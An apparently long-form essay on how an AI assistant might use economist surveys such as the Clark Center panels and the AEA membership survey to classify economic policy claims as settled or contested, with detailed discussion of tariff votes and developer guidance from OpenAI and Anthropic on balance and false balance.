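# Using economist surveys to decide which economic policy claims an AI assistant should treat as settled

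## The decision an assistant has to make about an economic claim

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about economic policy. The companies that make these two assistants have published roughly the same guidance on how to answer questions. An assistant should state well-supported facts plainly and present several views where informed people disagree. Economics has claims of both sorts, and they look much alike to a non-economist. Surveys of economists offer one way to tell them apart. For example, the Clark Center (formerly the IGM Forum) at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business asks panels of invited academic economists to vote on short statements about policy.

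A user might ask an assistant any of these three questions. Will a tariff on imported washing machines raise the price I pay? Would rent control make apartments in my city easier to afford? If my state raises its minimum wage, will people lose their jobs?

An assistant can answer the tariff question plainly by saying that the importer pays the duty and shoppers bear much of it. It can also survey the views, reporting that critics warn of higher prices while supporters say foreign producers absorb the cost and domestic factories gain. For rent control, the plain answer might be that the policy holds rents down for the tenants it covers and leaves fewer apartments for everyone else. A survey of views would present the arguments of tenants' groups and landlords and let the reader choose. On the minimum wage question, some people plainly answer yes and others no, and the assistant could also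 report that the answer is disputed. All of these answers would read as competent and polite, and the assistant can't tell from the wording of the questions which kind is right.

### Settled claims, contested claims and value judgements

An assistant may state a settled claim as the finding of the field, as long as it includes the claim's limits. For example, a general finding about tariffs doesn't give the price of one washing machine next spring, and a finding about moderate increases in the minimum wage may not apply to very large ones. A claim is contested if informed economists are divided or mostly unsure about it, and the assistant should then report the disagreement. Both labels describe expert opinion, so a settled claim can still turn out to be false, and there may well be a true answer to a contested question that economists don't yet generally accept.

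The labels fit best on claims about what a policy does, which evidence could in principle confirm or refute, such as "Rent control reduces the number of apartments for rent." "Rent control is worth it, because long-standing tenants deserve to stay in their homes" is mostly a value judgement, a claim about what is fair, desirable or worthwhile, and evidence about effects cannot decide it alone. Users rarely separate the two, and they have no reason to. The rent question above involves both, although it sounds purely factual, because it leaves open whether apartments should become easier to afford for a family that already has a lease or for a nurse who moves to the city next year. Even if economists agreed completely about what happens to each of them, the user would still have to decide whose rent matters more.

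False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. An even-handed answer is accurate when the field is evenly divided, so readers cannot detect false balance from the answer alone without knowing the state of the field.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

A model specification is a developer's published document on how its AI models should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own a formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The rules are targets, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect them.

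OpenAI sorts questions into kinds under the heading "Assume an objective point of view". For factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. For matters of personal preference, such as anchovy ice cream, it should chat and respect the user's taste. For moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally supply context, including laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, without taking a stance. Fundamental violations of human rights are an exception, and the assistant should clearly state that slavery and genocide are wrong.

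Economic policy doesn't fit this scheme well because its questions often mix facts and values. "Should my city adopt rent control?" is worded like the euthanasia question, but much of the disagreement is about how rent control affects rents and building, which is a factual matter like the shape of the Earth. An assistant that stayed neutral because of the word "should" would do so even on the parts that evidence can answer, while one that treated the whole topic as factual would present a judgment about fairness as a research finding.

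Two other OpenAI rules are more relevant. On topics with multiple perspectives, the assistant should describe the significant views fairly, give the strongest arguments for each position, and allocate attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Where there is no moral ambiguity and no valid opposing perspective, it should answer straightforwardly, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". OpenAI illustrates the second rule with the question of whether tall people may play sports, which doesn't help an assistant decide how to treat claims about the minimum wage.

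The closest thing to an economic example is a model answer to the question of whether taxes on the wealthy should go up. The answer that OpenAI marks as compliant begins with the benefits, which are significant revenue for healthcare, education and infrastructure and, according to some proponents, greater fairness. It then says opponents suggest that higher taxes could discourage investment, slow growth and drive wealth abroad. It ends on the need to balance revenue, economic impact and society's values about fairness and efficiency. This is a sensible reply to a "should" question, but it contains at least four claims about effects. The assistant states as fact that the tax can raise significant revenue, but attributes the claims of harm to investment and growth to opponents. That wording is right if economists agree more about the revenue than about the growth, and perhaps they do. But the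 answer gives no magnitudes and doesn't indicate how many economists hold either view, so a reader can't tell whether the difference in wording reflects the research or an accident of drafting. An assistant that learned this pattern and applied it to "do tariffs raise prices?" would produce false balance.

These quotations come from the version of October 27, 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two later updates, dated December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026. The December update dealt mainly with teenage users. The August update, among other things, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The notes mention no change to the guidance on balance, although they also refer to small edits that they don't describe. The clarification about premises matters for economics because a question can contain an economic claim. A user who asks how much foreign exporters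 will pay into the treasury under a new tariff assumes that exporters pay it, and the assistant has to classify that claim before it can decide whether to correct it.

Where OpenAI describes kinds of question, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes character traits. *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should be calibrated, basing its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning even when this puts it in tension with official scientific or government bodies. Claude should also offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and by default keep a professional reticence about its personal opinions on hot-button political issues such as abortion. But a passage on courage says Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice", a breach of honesty.

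A separate list of ideal behaviours on politics contains the rule most relevant to the three questions. Anthropic wants Claude to maintain factual accuracy on any topic and to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Suppose economists largely agree about the effects of rent control while the public divides over its fairness. Because of the "or", the lack of moral consensus alone would, on a literal reading, call for multiple perspectives on all of rent control, including its effects. A more sensible reading applies the test to each part separately, so the assistant states the effects plainly and gives several perspectives on the fairness. That reading works only if the assistant can separate the two parts of the question.

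Neither company means these rules to cover everything an assistant writes about economics. OpenAI lets developers and users override the default of objectivity. In one of its examples, a user says that taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change his mind, and the assistant complies. Anthropic likewise exempts persuasive essays and role-play from its honesty norms, because Claude and the user both know that such text does not express Claude's own view. An assistant has to decide whether a claim is settled or contested when someone sincerely wants to know whether it is true.

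### The missing measure of consensus

Both companies make the form of the answer depend on how much people agree, but the passages above do not explain how the assistant should determine this. They do not name a survey, specify whose agreement counts, or give a level of agreement above which a claim counts as settled.

"Acceptance" could mean acceptance among economists, among all scholars who study the subject, or among the public. These can differ widely, since a policy may be popular with voters while most specialists doubt that it works. OpenAI also does not explain what to do when "evidential support", the second quantity in its rule, conflicts with acceptance. The two developers' rules also behave differently as agreement rises. Suppose seven in ten economists accept a claim, one in ten rejects it and the rest are unsure. Under the proportional rule, the majority view gets most of the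 space, and slightly more agreement would give it slightly more. Under Anthropic's rule, the assistant must first decide whether seven in ten is a consensus, and the form of its answer changes once agreement reaches that threshold.

Without a measure of economists' views, an assistant presumably relies on the impression left by its training, which depends partly on how often each view appears in its training text. Public argument about tariffs includes far more politicians and commentators than trade economists, and a view can be common in such text because it is useful in campaigns.

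Without a measure of what is settled, an assistant will also find it hard to be consistent. In its guidance against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), OpenAI asks that the factual parts of an answer to an objective question stay the same however the user phrases the question. So a user who writes "tariffs are just a tax on us, right?" and one who writes "tariffs make foreigners pay, right?" should receive the same facts. If the assistant judges afresh each time whether the matter is settled, the phrasing may sway its judgement. A classification fixed in advance reduces that risk.

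### Two errors and who pays for them

The assistant can mistakenly call a contested claim settled. Suppose economists disagree about whether a given increase in the minimum wage reduces employment, and the assistant tells every user that it does. A low-paid worker deciding how to vote on a ballot measure would never learn that serious researchers think otherwise. If the assistant instead said that the increase has no such effect, it would equally mislead a small restaurant owner who wants to know what to expect. OpenAI lists the selective omission of viewpoints as a way an assistant might steer people. Anthropic points out that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them toward one view could affect society far more than one person's opinion does. Readers of a newspaper columnist who overstates the case can find other views in the same paper, but an assistant repeats its overstatement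 in every conversation on the subject. The mistake also hurts the developer, because people whose side the assistant rejects will reasonably conclude that it is partisan.

The assistant can also err by calling a settled claim contested. This harms people who needed the finding, such as a manufacturer that buys imported steel and has to set next year's prices, or a voter who would have opposed a tariff if she had known who pays for it. The protected industry benefits, because it doesn't have to win the argument among economists if the public believes they are split. This error is harder to notice, because readers can't tell what a bland answer leaves out, and few people complain that an answer is too balanced. A company that monitors complaints will therefore probably drift toward this error. Anthropic tries to counter this drift by insisting that an unhelpful answer is never automatically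 the safe one, and by listing selective emphasis and misleading implicature as forms of deception.

Which error is worse? OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes of an answer from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Let *a* be what the user loses when the assistant hedges a claim that is true, and let *b* be the harm that hedging prevents when the claim is false. If the claim is true with probability *p*, the plain statement does better on average when

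*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *b*, or equivalently *p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* and *b* are equal, the assistant should state plainly any claim that is more likely true than false. If a confident mistake does nine times as much damage as a needless hedge, it should do so only when *p* exceeds 0.9. The ranking gives the order of the outcomes but not how far apart they are, so it doesn't imply a particular cut-off. Someone has to decide how bad each error is, and the answer may differ between a student's homework and a firm's investment.

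In this calculation, the probability that a claim is true is not the same as the share of economists who accept it. Eighty per cent of economists could agree on a claim that is almost certainly true, or they could share a mistake. False balance is also worse than the hedge in the formula. An assistant that hedges expresses doubt about the claim, but one that says economists are evenly split when most are on one side also misinforms the user about what economists think.

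### A survey as the test, and the case for weighing the evidence directly

A survey of economists provides the kind of measure that the specifications lack. Its results are public and dated, so a user who distrusts the assistant can look up the vote and see how old it is. Two people who apply the same rule to the same poll will reach the same classification, whatever their politics, and can reapply the rule after the next poll. The developer also does not choose the result, which matters in economics because an AI company has its own interests there. It pays corporate taxes, buys imported hardware and sells products that may replace workers, so users have some reason to prefer that its staff not decide in private which claims about taxation, trade or employment are settled.

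The rival view is that the assistant should weigh the evidence itself. On this view, economists' votes only summarise what the voters made of the research, so an assistant that can read the studies loses information if it just counts votes. A poll also can't reflect a study published a month later. Panels vote on a limited number of statements, while users ask about a much wider range of policies. And experts can be wrong together. Anthropic's guidance supports this position fairly directly, since it ties confidence to evidence and reasoning even when that means disagreeing with official bodies, and a panel of professors has less standing than an official body. The company also generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules, because rules don't cover every situation and lead to poor outcomes when people follow them rigidly.

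The best reply comes from the same document, where Anthropic writes that rules make most sense when errors are severe enough that predictability matters, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment invites manipulation. Politically charged economics arguably meets the last two conditions. Users on every side will push the assistant to endorse their position, and no outsider can inspect how a model weighed forty studies of the minimum wage against each other. The model's answer can be equally fluent whether it weighed them well or badly. If a survey-based rule misclassifies a claim, a critic can at least check the poll and the cut-off and point to the mistake.

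The disagreement narrows once one distinguishes reporting a poll from asserting the claim it asked about. The poll alone is enough to determine whether "Most of the economists on this panel agreed that the tariff would raise prices" is true, and the assistant can add a newer study that points the other way. "The tariff will raise prices" is a stronger claim, and basing it on the poll requires assuming that the panel is a good guide to the evidence. Settled claims are of this stronger kind. In OpenAI's terms, a survey measures acceptance among the economists it covers, and it measures evidential support only to the extent that they voted on the evidence rather than on habit or political sympathy.

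## Which economists are surveyed, and how

A survey measures agreement only among the economists who answer it, and the surveys in regular use in the United States reach different groups. The Clark Center polls small panels of invited professors. Academic researchers have sent a questionnaire roughly once a decade to members of the American Economic Association (AEA), the main professional society for US economists. The National Association for Business Economics (NABE) polls its members, many of whom are company economists, twice a year.

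### The Clark Center panels

The Initiative on Global Markets (IGM), a research centre at Chicago Booth, created its panel of US economists in 2011. It later added panels for Europe and finance. The European panel started with 50 economists from 27 universities and business schools. The centre is now called the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets, but many people still call its surveys the IGM polls.

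The centre chooses the members itself. The Dangerous Economist's *Economists debate issues at new online policy forum* (2011) reproduces the centre's original account of the selection. The centre wanted distinguished senior faculty with a keen interest in public policy from the most elite US research universities. It also wanted a range of fields, regions and ages, and a mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents. The first members included Nobel laureates, journal editors and former presidential advisers from both parties, and the centre saw it as an advantage that journalists would know their names.

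The panel came from very few institutions. According to the website Adam Smith, Esq., it launched with seven members from Stanford, six each from Chicago and Harvard, five each from Berkeley, MIT and Princeton, four from Yale and one from the Institute for Advanced Study. Two years later the Clark Center added ten more, all from the same seven universities. A few panelists have since moved to institutions outside that group. Anil Kashyap, codirector of the center when it took Clark's name, also votes on the US panel.

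At first, the centre asked panelists to vote every week. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013), an early analysis of the votes, reports that panelists and members of the public can suggest questions, and that the centre usually sends panelists a draft so that they can point out unclear wording. Each panelist then gets the final statement by email and may consult any source before answering. Since September 2022, the centre has used only two words for the size of an effect, which the Clark Center defines on its *US Economic Experts Panel* page. An effect is "substantial" if it is large enough to matter for the behaviour involved, and "measurable" if its direction is clear but experts might disagree about whether it is substantial. An economist who expects a tariff to raise prices slightly could therefore agree that the effect would be "measurable" but disagree that it would be "substantial".

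Panelists can strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree. They can also choose "uncertain" if they know the subject and find the evidence ambiguous, or "no opinion" if they feel unqualified to vote. Each voter reports a confidence from 1 to 10 and may add a comment.

### What a poll page contains

The page for a Clark Center poll on artificial intelligence and growth, for example, has two statements. The first is that using AI over the next ten years will substantially raise the growth of real income per person in the US and Western Europe over the following two decades. The second is that AI's effect on growth will be substantially bigger than the internet's has been. Below each statement are two charts of the responses, one weighted by confidence, and a table listing each panelist's university, vote, confidence and any comments, with a link to their voting history.

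The page lists 41 economists, three of whom did not answer. Eleven commented on the first statement, and their comments add information that is missing from the charts. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford wrote, "I am confident that this is uncertain", because she had seen no convincing analysis of how AI would affect the whole economy. A high confidence score can therefore mean that an economist is sure nobody knows the answer. Eric Maskin of Harvard thought growth would probably rise very substantially in the end, but that this might take more than ten years. His comment is more useful than his vote for judging whether AI will make people richer, because the vote also had to account for timing.

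The votes are public and attached to names, so outsiders can recount them. *Data from scraping the IGM Economic Experts Panel website on 4/8/2015*, by the GitHub user elidourado (2015), collects them in a single file. In one entry, Daron Acemoglu of MIT disagrees, with a confidence of 5, that the US Federal Reserve should wait for inflation to rise clearly before raising interest rates. His stated reason is that very low rates may encourage misallocated capital and the wrong kind of risk-taking. A developer could use such a file to check a classification or try a different rule on the same votes.

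A chart shows only how the panel voted at the time. When the centre added the ten new members, it asked them to vote on 16 earlier statements and asked the original panelists whether they had changed their minds. It published the new votes and the revotes but left the charts as they were. The panel's membership also changes. The Clark Center's *Panelists* page now lists five of the 41 economists in the AI poll as alumni and one as on hiatus. An assistant that cites a chart from 2012 should give its date and, if the claim matters, look for revotes.

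### Surveys of a wider membership

The AEA questionnaires began in 1976 with a survey by Kearl and three co-authors, who asked whether the profession was as confused as it seemed. Alston, Kearl and Vaughan repeated it in 1990, and Fuller and Geide-Stevenson did so in 2000 and 2011. In the latest round, which ran from December 2020 into 2021, Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez put 46 propositions to AEA members (*Consensus among economists 2020*, 2021). Of these, 22 had appeared in every round since 1990. This repetition is the main strength of the series because readers can follow opinion on the same propositions over three decades.

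The AEA emailed the anonymous questionnaire to about 8,100 members who had said they were willing to take part in survey research. Nearly 22%, or 1,770 people, sent usable answers. The researchers then removed people outside the United States, likely duplicates and almost empty forms, which left 1,436 responses, more than double the number in earlier rounds. About 64% of the respondents worked in academia, 13% in business and 13% in government.

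Respondents could agree, agree with provisos or disagree. They had two ways to accept a proposition and one to reject it, but could not say that the evidence was unclear. They could skip a proposition, but skips are hard to interpret because fewer people answered the later propositions, which suggests that some were tired rather than unsure.

NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) summarises answers that 152 members gave between January 29 and February 9. NABE mostly asks for forecasts and for opinions about what the government should do, which limits the survey's use here. For example, it asked whether members supported having Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored housing agencies, buy roughly $200 billion of mortgage-backed securities to lower mortgage rates, and about half (51%) were opposed. By contrast, the Clark Center asked its US panel around the same time whether such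 purchases would make home ownership measurably more affordable. A NABE member could believe that the purchases would work and still oppose them as a risk to taxpayers, so the 51% can't settle whether they would work.

| | Clark Center panels | AEA membership survey, 2020–21 | NABE policy survey, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Invited senior academics, mostly at elite US and European universities | AEA members willing to take part in survey research | NABE members |
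| Sample size | 38 of the 41 US panelists in the AI poll | 1,436 after exclusions | 152 |
| Response rate | 93% in the AI poll | About 22% before exclusions | Not given in NABE's summary |
| Frequency | Weekly at first, now "regularly" | About once a decade | Twice a year |
| Topics | Current policy questions of many kinds | Broad propositions on trade, budgets, wages, inequality, regulation and climate | Budgets, interest rates, recession, immigration, housing, trade |
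| Answers | Agree to disagree in four steps, "uncertain" or "no opinion", plus confidence | Agree, agree with provisos, disagree | Varies by question; many ask for support or a forecast |
| Named votes | Yes | No | No |

### Why start with the small panel

The centre's original description defends the size of the panel on statistical grounds, saying that about 40 opinions are adequate if the sample is representative. Even a random sample of 40 would be fairly imprecise. If half of all economists accepted a claim, the share in such a sample would have a standard error of

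√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.08,

or 8 percentage points, and about 19 samples in 20 would give a figure between 35% and 65%. But the centre did not draw its panelists at random, so this formula can't tell us how far their votes are from those of the whole profession. Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, a blog post, criticises Gordon and Dahl on this point, for presenting agreement among 41 selected people as agreement among economists in general. I̶t̶'s a fair objection to that inference.

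 The panel is better understood as a nearly complete poll of a small group whose members anyone can look up.

The AEA survey is broader, but it isn't a random sample either, because its respondents volunteered twice, first for survey research in general and then for this questionnaire. About 22% of those invited answered, and nobody knows what the other 78% think. If 80% of respondents accept a proposition but only 60% of non-respondents would have, the true figure for everyone invited is about 64%. A large sample doesn't correct this kind of error. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez found that their respondents closely resembled the more than 10,000 people who answered a separate AEA survey in 2018, which is somewhat reassuring, although people can be alike in age, sex and employer and still differ in their opinions.

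For an assistant, the panel's main advantages are speed and detail. The Clark Center can ask about a particular tariff while people are still arguing about it, whereas the most recent AEA answers are more than five years old. The AEA propositions are also deliberately short and broad, while many users ask about a specific policy. The panelists are career researchers, whereas every AEA respondent gets the same 46 propositions, so a health economist is also asked about exchange rates.

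Professors whose votes are published under their names have a reason to think before voting, and readers can ask them to defend their answers. But they may also hesitate to take positions that would annoy colleagues, while anonymous AEA members can take such positions freely. This is one reason to keep the AEA membership survey as a second source, especially for broad claims that it has repeated over several rounds.

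### Should a specialist's vote count for more?

A labour economist has probably read more minimum wage research than a macroeconomist, but their votes count equally in the unweighted chart. Gordon and Dahl tested whether this matters, using the answers to 80 questions from the panel's first 13 months. They called a panelist an expert on a question if the question's field overlapped with the panelist's primary programme at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of economists organised by field.

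Specialists reported more confidence than their colleagues, by about 0.7 points on the ten-point scale. When Gordon and Dahl compared answers to the same question, specialists were also about 3 percentage points less likely to be uncertain or to have no opinion. Roughly 25% of all responses fell into those two categories. But specialists were not detectably more likely to reject the majority view.

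So counting all votes equally probably does little harm on most questions. An average over 80 questions could still hide a topic on which the specialists disagree with everyone else, and the minimum wage might be one. Checking a single topic is hard because a panel of about 40 that covers all of economics has few specialists in any one field. If there are six labour economists, one changed vote moves the share of them who agree by 17 percentage points.

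It also isn't always obvious who the specialists are. The Clark Center's poll on a $15 federal minimum wage had one statement about the employment of low-wage workers and another about total output in the US economy. Labour economists are the natural experts on the first, but macroeconomists are at least as qualified to judge the second. The centre lists its panelists' universities but not their fields, so whoever classifies the claim has to decide who counts as a specialist, and should do so before looking at the votes. A reasonable procedure is to count everyone equally and then read the specialists' votes and comments. If most specialists lean the other way, the assistant shouldn't call the claim settled based on the full panel's vote.

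The centre's other surveys sometimes offer a better comparison. It runs a separate survey of US macroeconomists with the *Financial Times*, and in early 2026 it put the same two housing statements to its US and Finance panels. The Finance panel also voted on whether the $200 billion of purchases would cut mortgage rates by more than a quarter of a percentage point, a question that suits its expertise.

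### What a US panel can say about other countries

The US panel has voted on whether the typical Greek would gain from a "yes" in the 2015 bailout referendum, how Brexit would affect incomes in Britain and the rest of the EU, and whether US intervention would raise growth in Venezuela. Its members may know the relevant theory very well but much less about Greek banks or Venezuelan oil fields. The European panel voted on a nearly identical statement about Brexit's effect on EU incomes, which provides a useful check on the US panel's votes.

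Most of the US polls concern US policy, and users elsewhere will ask about policy in their own countries. How well a vote applies to another country depends on the claim. If panelists agree that a tariff raises the price of the imported good, their reasoning also applies to Canada. A vote on a $15 minimum wage is much harder to apply elsewhere, because the effect depends on how $15 compares with local wages and on how employers and unions set pay. An assistant answering someone in Poland should use a European poll if there is one, and otherwise say that the vote was about the United States.

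Much of the world has no suitable panel. Every institution on the centre's list is in the United States or Europe. Some panelists study poorer countries, but a user in Kenya who asks about fuel subsidies would be relying on economists who mostly work on other topics and live elsewhere.

### Conditions for using a survey

A developer can reasonably accept a survey as a source for classifying claims if it meets these conditions:

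- The organiser publishes the exact statement and the date of the vote. A newspaper's summary of the result isn't enough, because a small change in wording can change the answer.
- The organiser explains whom it asked, how it chose them and how many replied.
- Respondents voted on what a policy does. Support for the policy is a different question.
- Respondents could say that they were unsure, and the organiser reports those answers separately from missing ones.
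- The group includes people who study the subject and who know the country in question, or one similar enough for the claim to carry over.

The Clark Center panels meet these conditions for many claims about US policy and for some about Europe. The AEA survey falls short on the fourth condition, so it is better used to check the panels' results than to replace them. NABE's survey often fails the third, although it is a good source for what business economists expect to happen.

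The list of requirements leaves out random sampling because none of these surveys would meet it. The assistant therefore has to describe accurately who was surveyed. After a Clark Center vote, it can say that "most of a panel of senior academic economists agreed", but it needs evidence from a wider survey to say that "most economists agree".

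## Matching a user's claim to a survey statement: tariffs

Users almost never word a claim the same way as the statement a panel voted on. For example, a user might tell an assistant that "foreigners pay the tariffs". The closest vote is from May 2019, when the Clark Center asked its US panel whether the burden of the latest import tariffs would probably "fall primarily on American households". The assistant needs to work out how the two statements differ before it uses that vote.

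Journalists sometimes skip this step. In the Clark Center's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* poll of 2018, all 40 panelists who answered disagreed that new US tariffs on the two metals would improve Americans' welfare. The Week's *Leading economists warn Donald Trump of ‘ruinous’ trade war* reported that every one of 43 economists had rejected this claim about "increased tariffs on imports". Three of the 43 didn't answer, and the poll covered only steel and aluminum. Most panelists would probably reject the broader claim too, but the magazine presented that guess as a count of votes.

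### Five steps from claim to classification

Whoever classifies a claim, whether a developer's staff or the assistant itself, can work through these steps:

1. Rewrite the claim as one sentence that could be true or false.
2. Name the policy, the place, the period, the outcome, the size of the effect and what the user is comparing the policy with.
3. Find the survey statement that shares the most of these features, and read it on the organiser's own page.
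4. List every difference between the two sentences.
5. Classify only the part of the claim that the statement covers.

"Foreigners pay the tariffs" could mean that foreigners owe the money to customs or that they end up poorer. The same ambiguity arose when the Hoover Institution asked 1,645 Americans in February 2025 who "is responsible for paying the tariff" when goods cross the border. The possible answers were the foreign manufacturer, the foreign government, the US importer and the consumer. The importer owes the money to customs, and establishing that doesn't require a survey of economists. Who ends up poorer depends on how far foreign producers cut their prices and how far US sellers raise theirs. Economists call this the incidence of the tariff, and the user's claim is probably about this. The rewritten claim is then "Foreign producers bear most of the cost of the tariffs that the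 US introduced in 2025, compared with having no such tariffs."

The sentence has to include the time period because "the tariffs" keep changing. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that a law on economic emergencies does not authorise the president to impose tariffs, as Northwestern University's *Northwestern experts on SCOTUS decision in tariff case* (2026) explains. A user who complained about "the tariffs" in 2025 may mean different duties from one who complained the following spring. There can be two rates even within one month. According to the Clark Center's *Tariffs and the Economy* (2025), the official rate in July 2025 was around 20%, but importers paid closer to 11%. Some goods had left port before the new rates applied, some companies had won exemptions, and many importers claimed relief under the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada.

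The nearest statement is the 2019 one, from the Clark Center's *China-US Trade War* poll. Of the 40 participating panelists, 32 agreed, six were uncertain, two had no opinion and nobody disagreed. The statement differs from the user's claim in at least three ways. It was about the tariffs of 2018 and 2019. It named American households as the main payers, while the user named foreigners. Its word "primarily" also leaves room for others to pay a share. David Autor of MIT agreed but added that the tariffs would also fall on Chinese consumers and producers. Robert Shimer of Chicago agreed only for the short run, because he expected some production to leave China later.

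So the assistant can say that most of this panel expected American households to bear most of the cost of the earlier tariffs. It can't cite the vote as evidence that foreigners pay nothing or that shoppers pay every dollar. Applying the result to the 2025 tariffs requires further evidence, which newer research may provide. The Council on Foreign Relations reported in 2026 that US businesses and consumers were bearing most of the cost.

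Few Americans make the strong version of the claim. In a March 2026 poll of 2,659 voters, reported by Columbia Gorge News, 12% thought foreign countries pay, while 38% thought everyone involved in the trade shares the burden. The latter view is consistent with the 2019 vote, since a shared cost can still fall mostly on one party.

### The votes on trade and tariffs

The Clark Center's US panel voted on statements about trade in general in 2012. One said that freer trade improves efficiency and gives consumers better choices, and that in the long run these gains are "much larger than any effects on employment". Another said that US citizens were on average better off with NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, than under the earlier rules. Of the 41 panelists, 37 answered. Richard Schmalensee of MIT wrote of the first statement, "If that's not right, almost all of economics is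 wrong." Others qualified the statements. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale wondered how long the long run is, Nancy Stokey of Chicago thought the gains from NAFTA had probably been very small, and Luigi Zingales of Chicago Booth stressed the words "on average", because the gains and losses fall on different people. Heritage Foundation's *Politicians Should Listen to Economists on Free Trade* (2013) listed "Free trade benefits the United States" among the points the economists had agreed on. That wording leaves out the long run and the comparison with employment.

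In the same year, the panel voted on whether trade with China makes most Americans better off. According to the blog antidismal (2013), 85% agreed and nobody disagreed.

The later votes are on particular tariffs. The table counts panelists, combining "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree". It draws on the two polls above, the Clark Center's *Trade Disruptions* poll, and its two polls of the US and European panels in the months around President Trump's return to office. The counts for the last two polls are calculated from the center's published percentages.

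| Statement, shortened | Panel and date | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | No opinion | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New steel and aluminium tariffs will improve Americans' welfare | US, 2018 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 3 |
| Global supply chains make tariffs substantially more costly than 25 years ago | US, 2018 | 33 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| The latest tariffs fall primarily on American households | US, May 2019 | 32 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
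| Poorer groups and regions feel the effects on prices and employment most | US, May 2019 | 25 | 13 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Doubling tariffs on Chinese solar components will substantially boost US cleantech jobs within five years | US, winter 2024–25 | 8 | 17 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Disruption from new tariffs and trade wars will measurably slow global growth over five years | US, winter 2024–25 | 33 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
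| Matching other countries' tariffs, value-added taxes and other barriers would substantially reduce the US trade deficit | Europe, early 2025 | 2 | 11 | 21 | 2 | 10 |
| The threat of retaliation substantially lowers the probability of a trade war | Europe, early 2025 | 13 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| If the threat fails, targeted retaliation leaves a country measurably better off | Europe, early 2025 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

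Press figures for these votes need checking against the original pages. Fortune's *Trump tariffs will hurt lower income Americans above all* (2019) put agreement on who pays at 86% "of respondents". The vote was 32 of 40, or 80%, and 86% matches the share weighted by confidence. The centre's most recent US polls, from the second half of 2026, cover subjects such as Social Security, defence spending and city-owned grocery stores, so an assistant asked about this year's tariffs will often have to start from an older vote.

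### What users say about tariffs

Suppose a user says that tariffs make the country richer. The steel and aluminium vote is the nearest match, and it was unanimous among those who answered, but it covered two metals that other American firms use as inputs. Anil Kashyap of Chicago Booth expected broad harm for that reason, which applies less well to a tariff on toys. An economist who rejected "will improve" might have expected no effect, but the comments suggest that most expected a net loss. Larry Samuelson of Yale thought a small number of people in metal production would gain "at great cost to many others". The 2012 statement on freer trade is more general, but it was about the long run. Together, the votes cover the claim well for steel and aluminium and partly for tariffs as a whole. In 2025, the Clark Center summarised its polls as showing that experts tend to think protectionism reduces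 welfare, slows growth and raises prices, with the size of the damage often unclear.

Sometimes the user means that tariffs make the country richer by closing the trade deficit. This combines two claims, and an assistant would have to match both. The first is that tariffs close the deficit. The European panel mostly rejected or doubted this for one kind of tariff, and several members commented that a deficit depends on how much a country saves and invests. The second is that closing the deficit makes the country richer. The Clark Center has a separate statement for this, on whether a typical country can raise its citizens' welfare with policies that increase its trade surplus.

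The claim that tariffs bring back factory jobs is harder to match to a survey statement. Gallup found in April 2025 that the American public was evenly divided on it. The only vote close to this claim is on solar components, where 18 panelists disagreed, 17 were uncertain and eight agreed. But this is one small industry, and the tariff would make its inputs more expensive. Christopher Udry of Northwestern thought employment in some protected companies would "surely rise" while jobs further down the product chain disappeared. Washing machines fit the first half of his comment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump and Vance are dead wrong* (2024), researchers found that the industry added about 1,200 jobs after the tariffs on imported machines, at a cost to consumers of about $815,000 per job.

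A tariff can therefore create jobs in the industry it protects, and an assistant that answered "tariffs don't create factory jobs" would be overstating the vote. A large gain in cleantech is contested, judging by the panel's votes. The solar vote doesn't settle whether tariffs raise manufacturing employment nationwide. Hufbauer and Zhang (2025), in *How Many Manufacturing Jobs Will Trump's Tariffs Create?*, conclude that high tariffs cannot restore the 27% share of the labour force that manufacturing had 60 years ago. The assistant can cite this as the conclusion of two researchers, but not as a survey result.

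None of the votes in the table covers the claim that tariffs protect national security. In 2025 the Clark Center polled its US panel on a statement about how "sanctions, export restrictions and tariffs in critical sectors" affect the welfare of the median American. Two other statements in that poll were about technological dominance in semiconductors, but they concerned export controls rather than tariffs. The assistant can break the security claim into smaller claims, such as that a steel tariff increases the country's capacity to make steel, and look for evidence on each. Whether extra capacity is worth higher prices is partly a value judgement.

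Finally, a user may say that tariffs win concessions from other governments. HarrisX's *Americans now split on Trump's tariffs as most expect higher prices* (2025) reported that 43% of voters expected reciprocal tariffs to do this. The European statement on threats also concerns bargaining, but the panel voted on whether the target of a tariff can deter it by threatening to retaliate. Autor came closer to the user's claim in 2019, when he remarked that tariffs had "gotten China's attention", but this was one economist's aside on a statement about poorer households. The claim therefore stays open, although the assistant can report what a particular government agreed to after a particular tariff.

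### How the size word changes the vote

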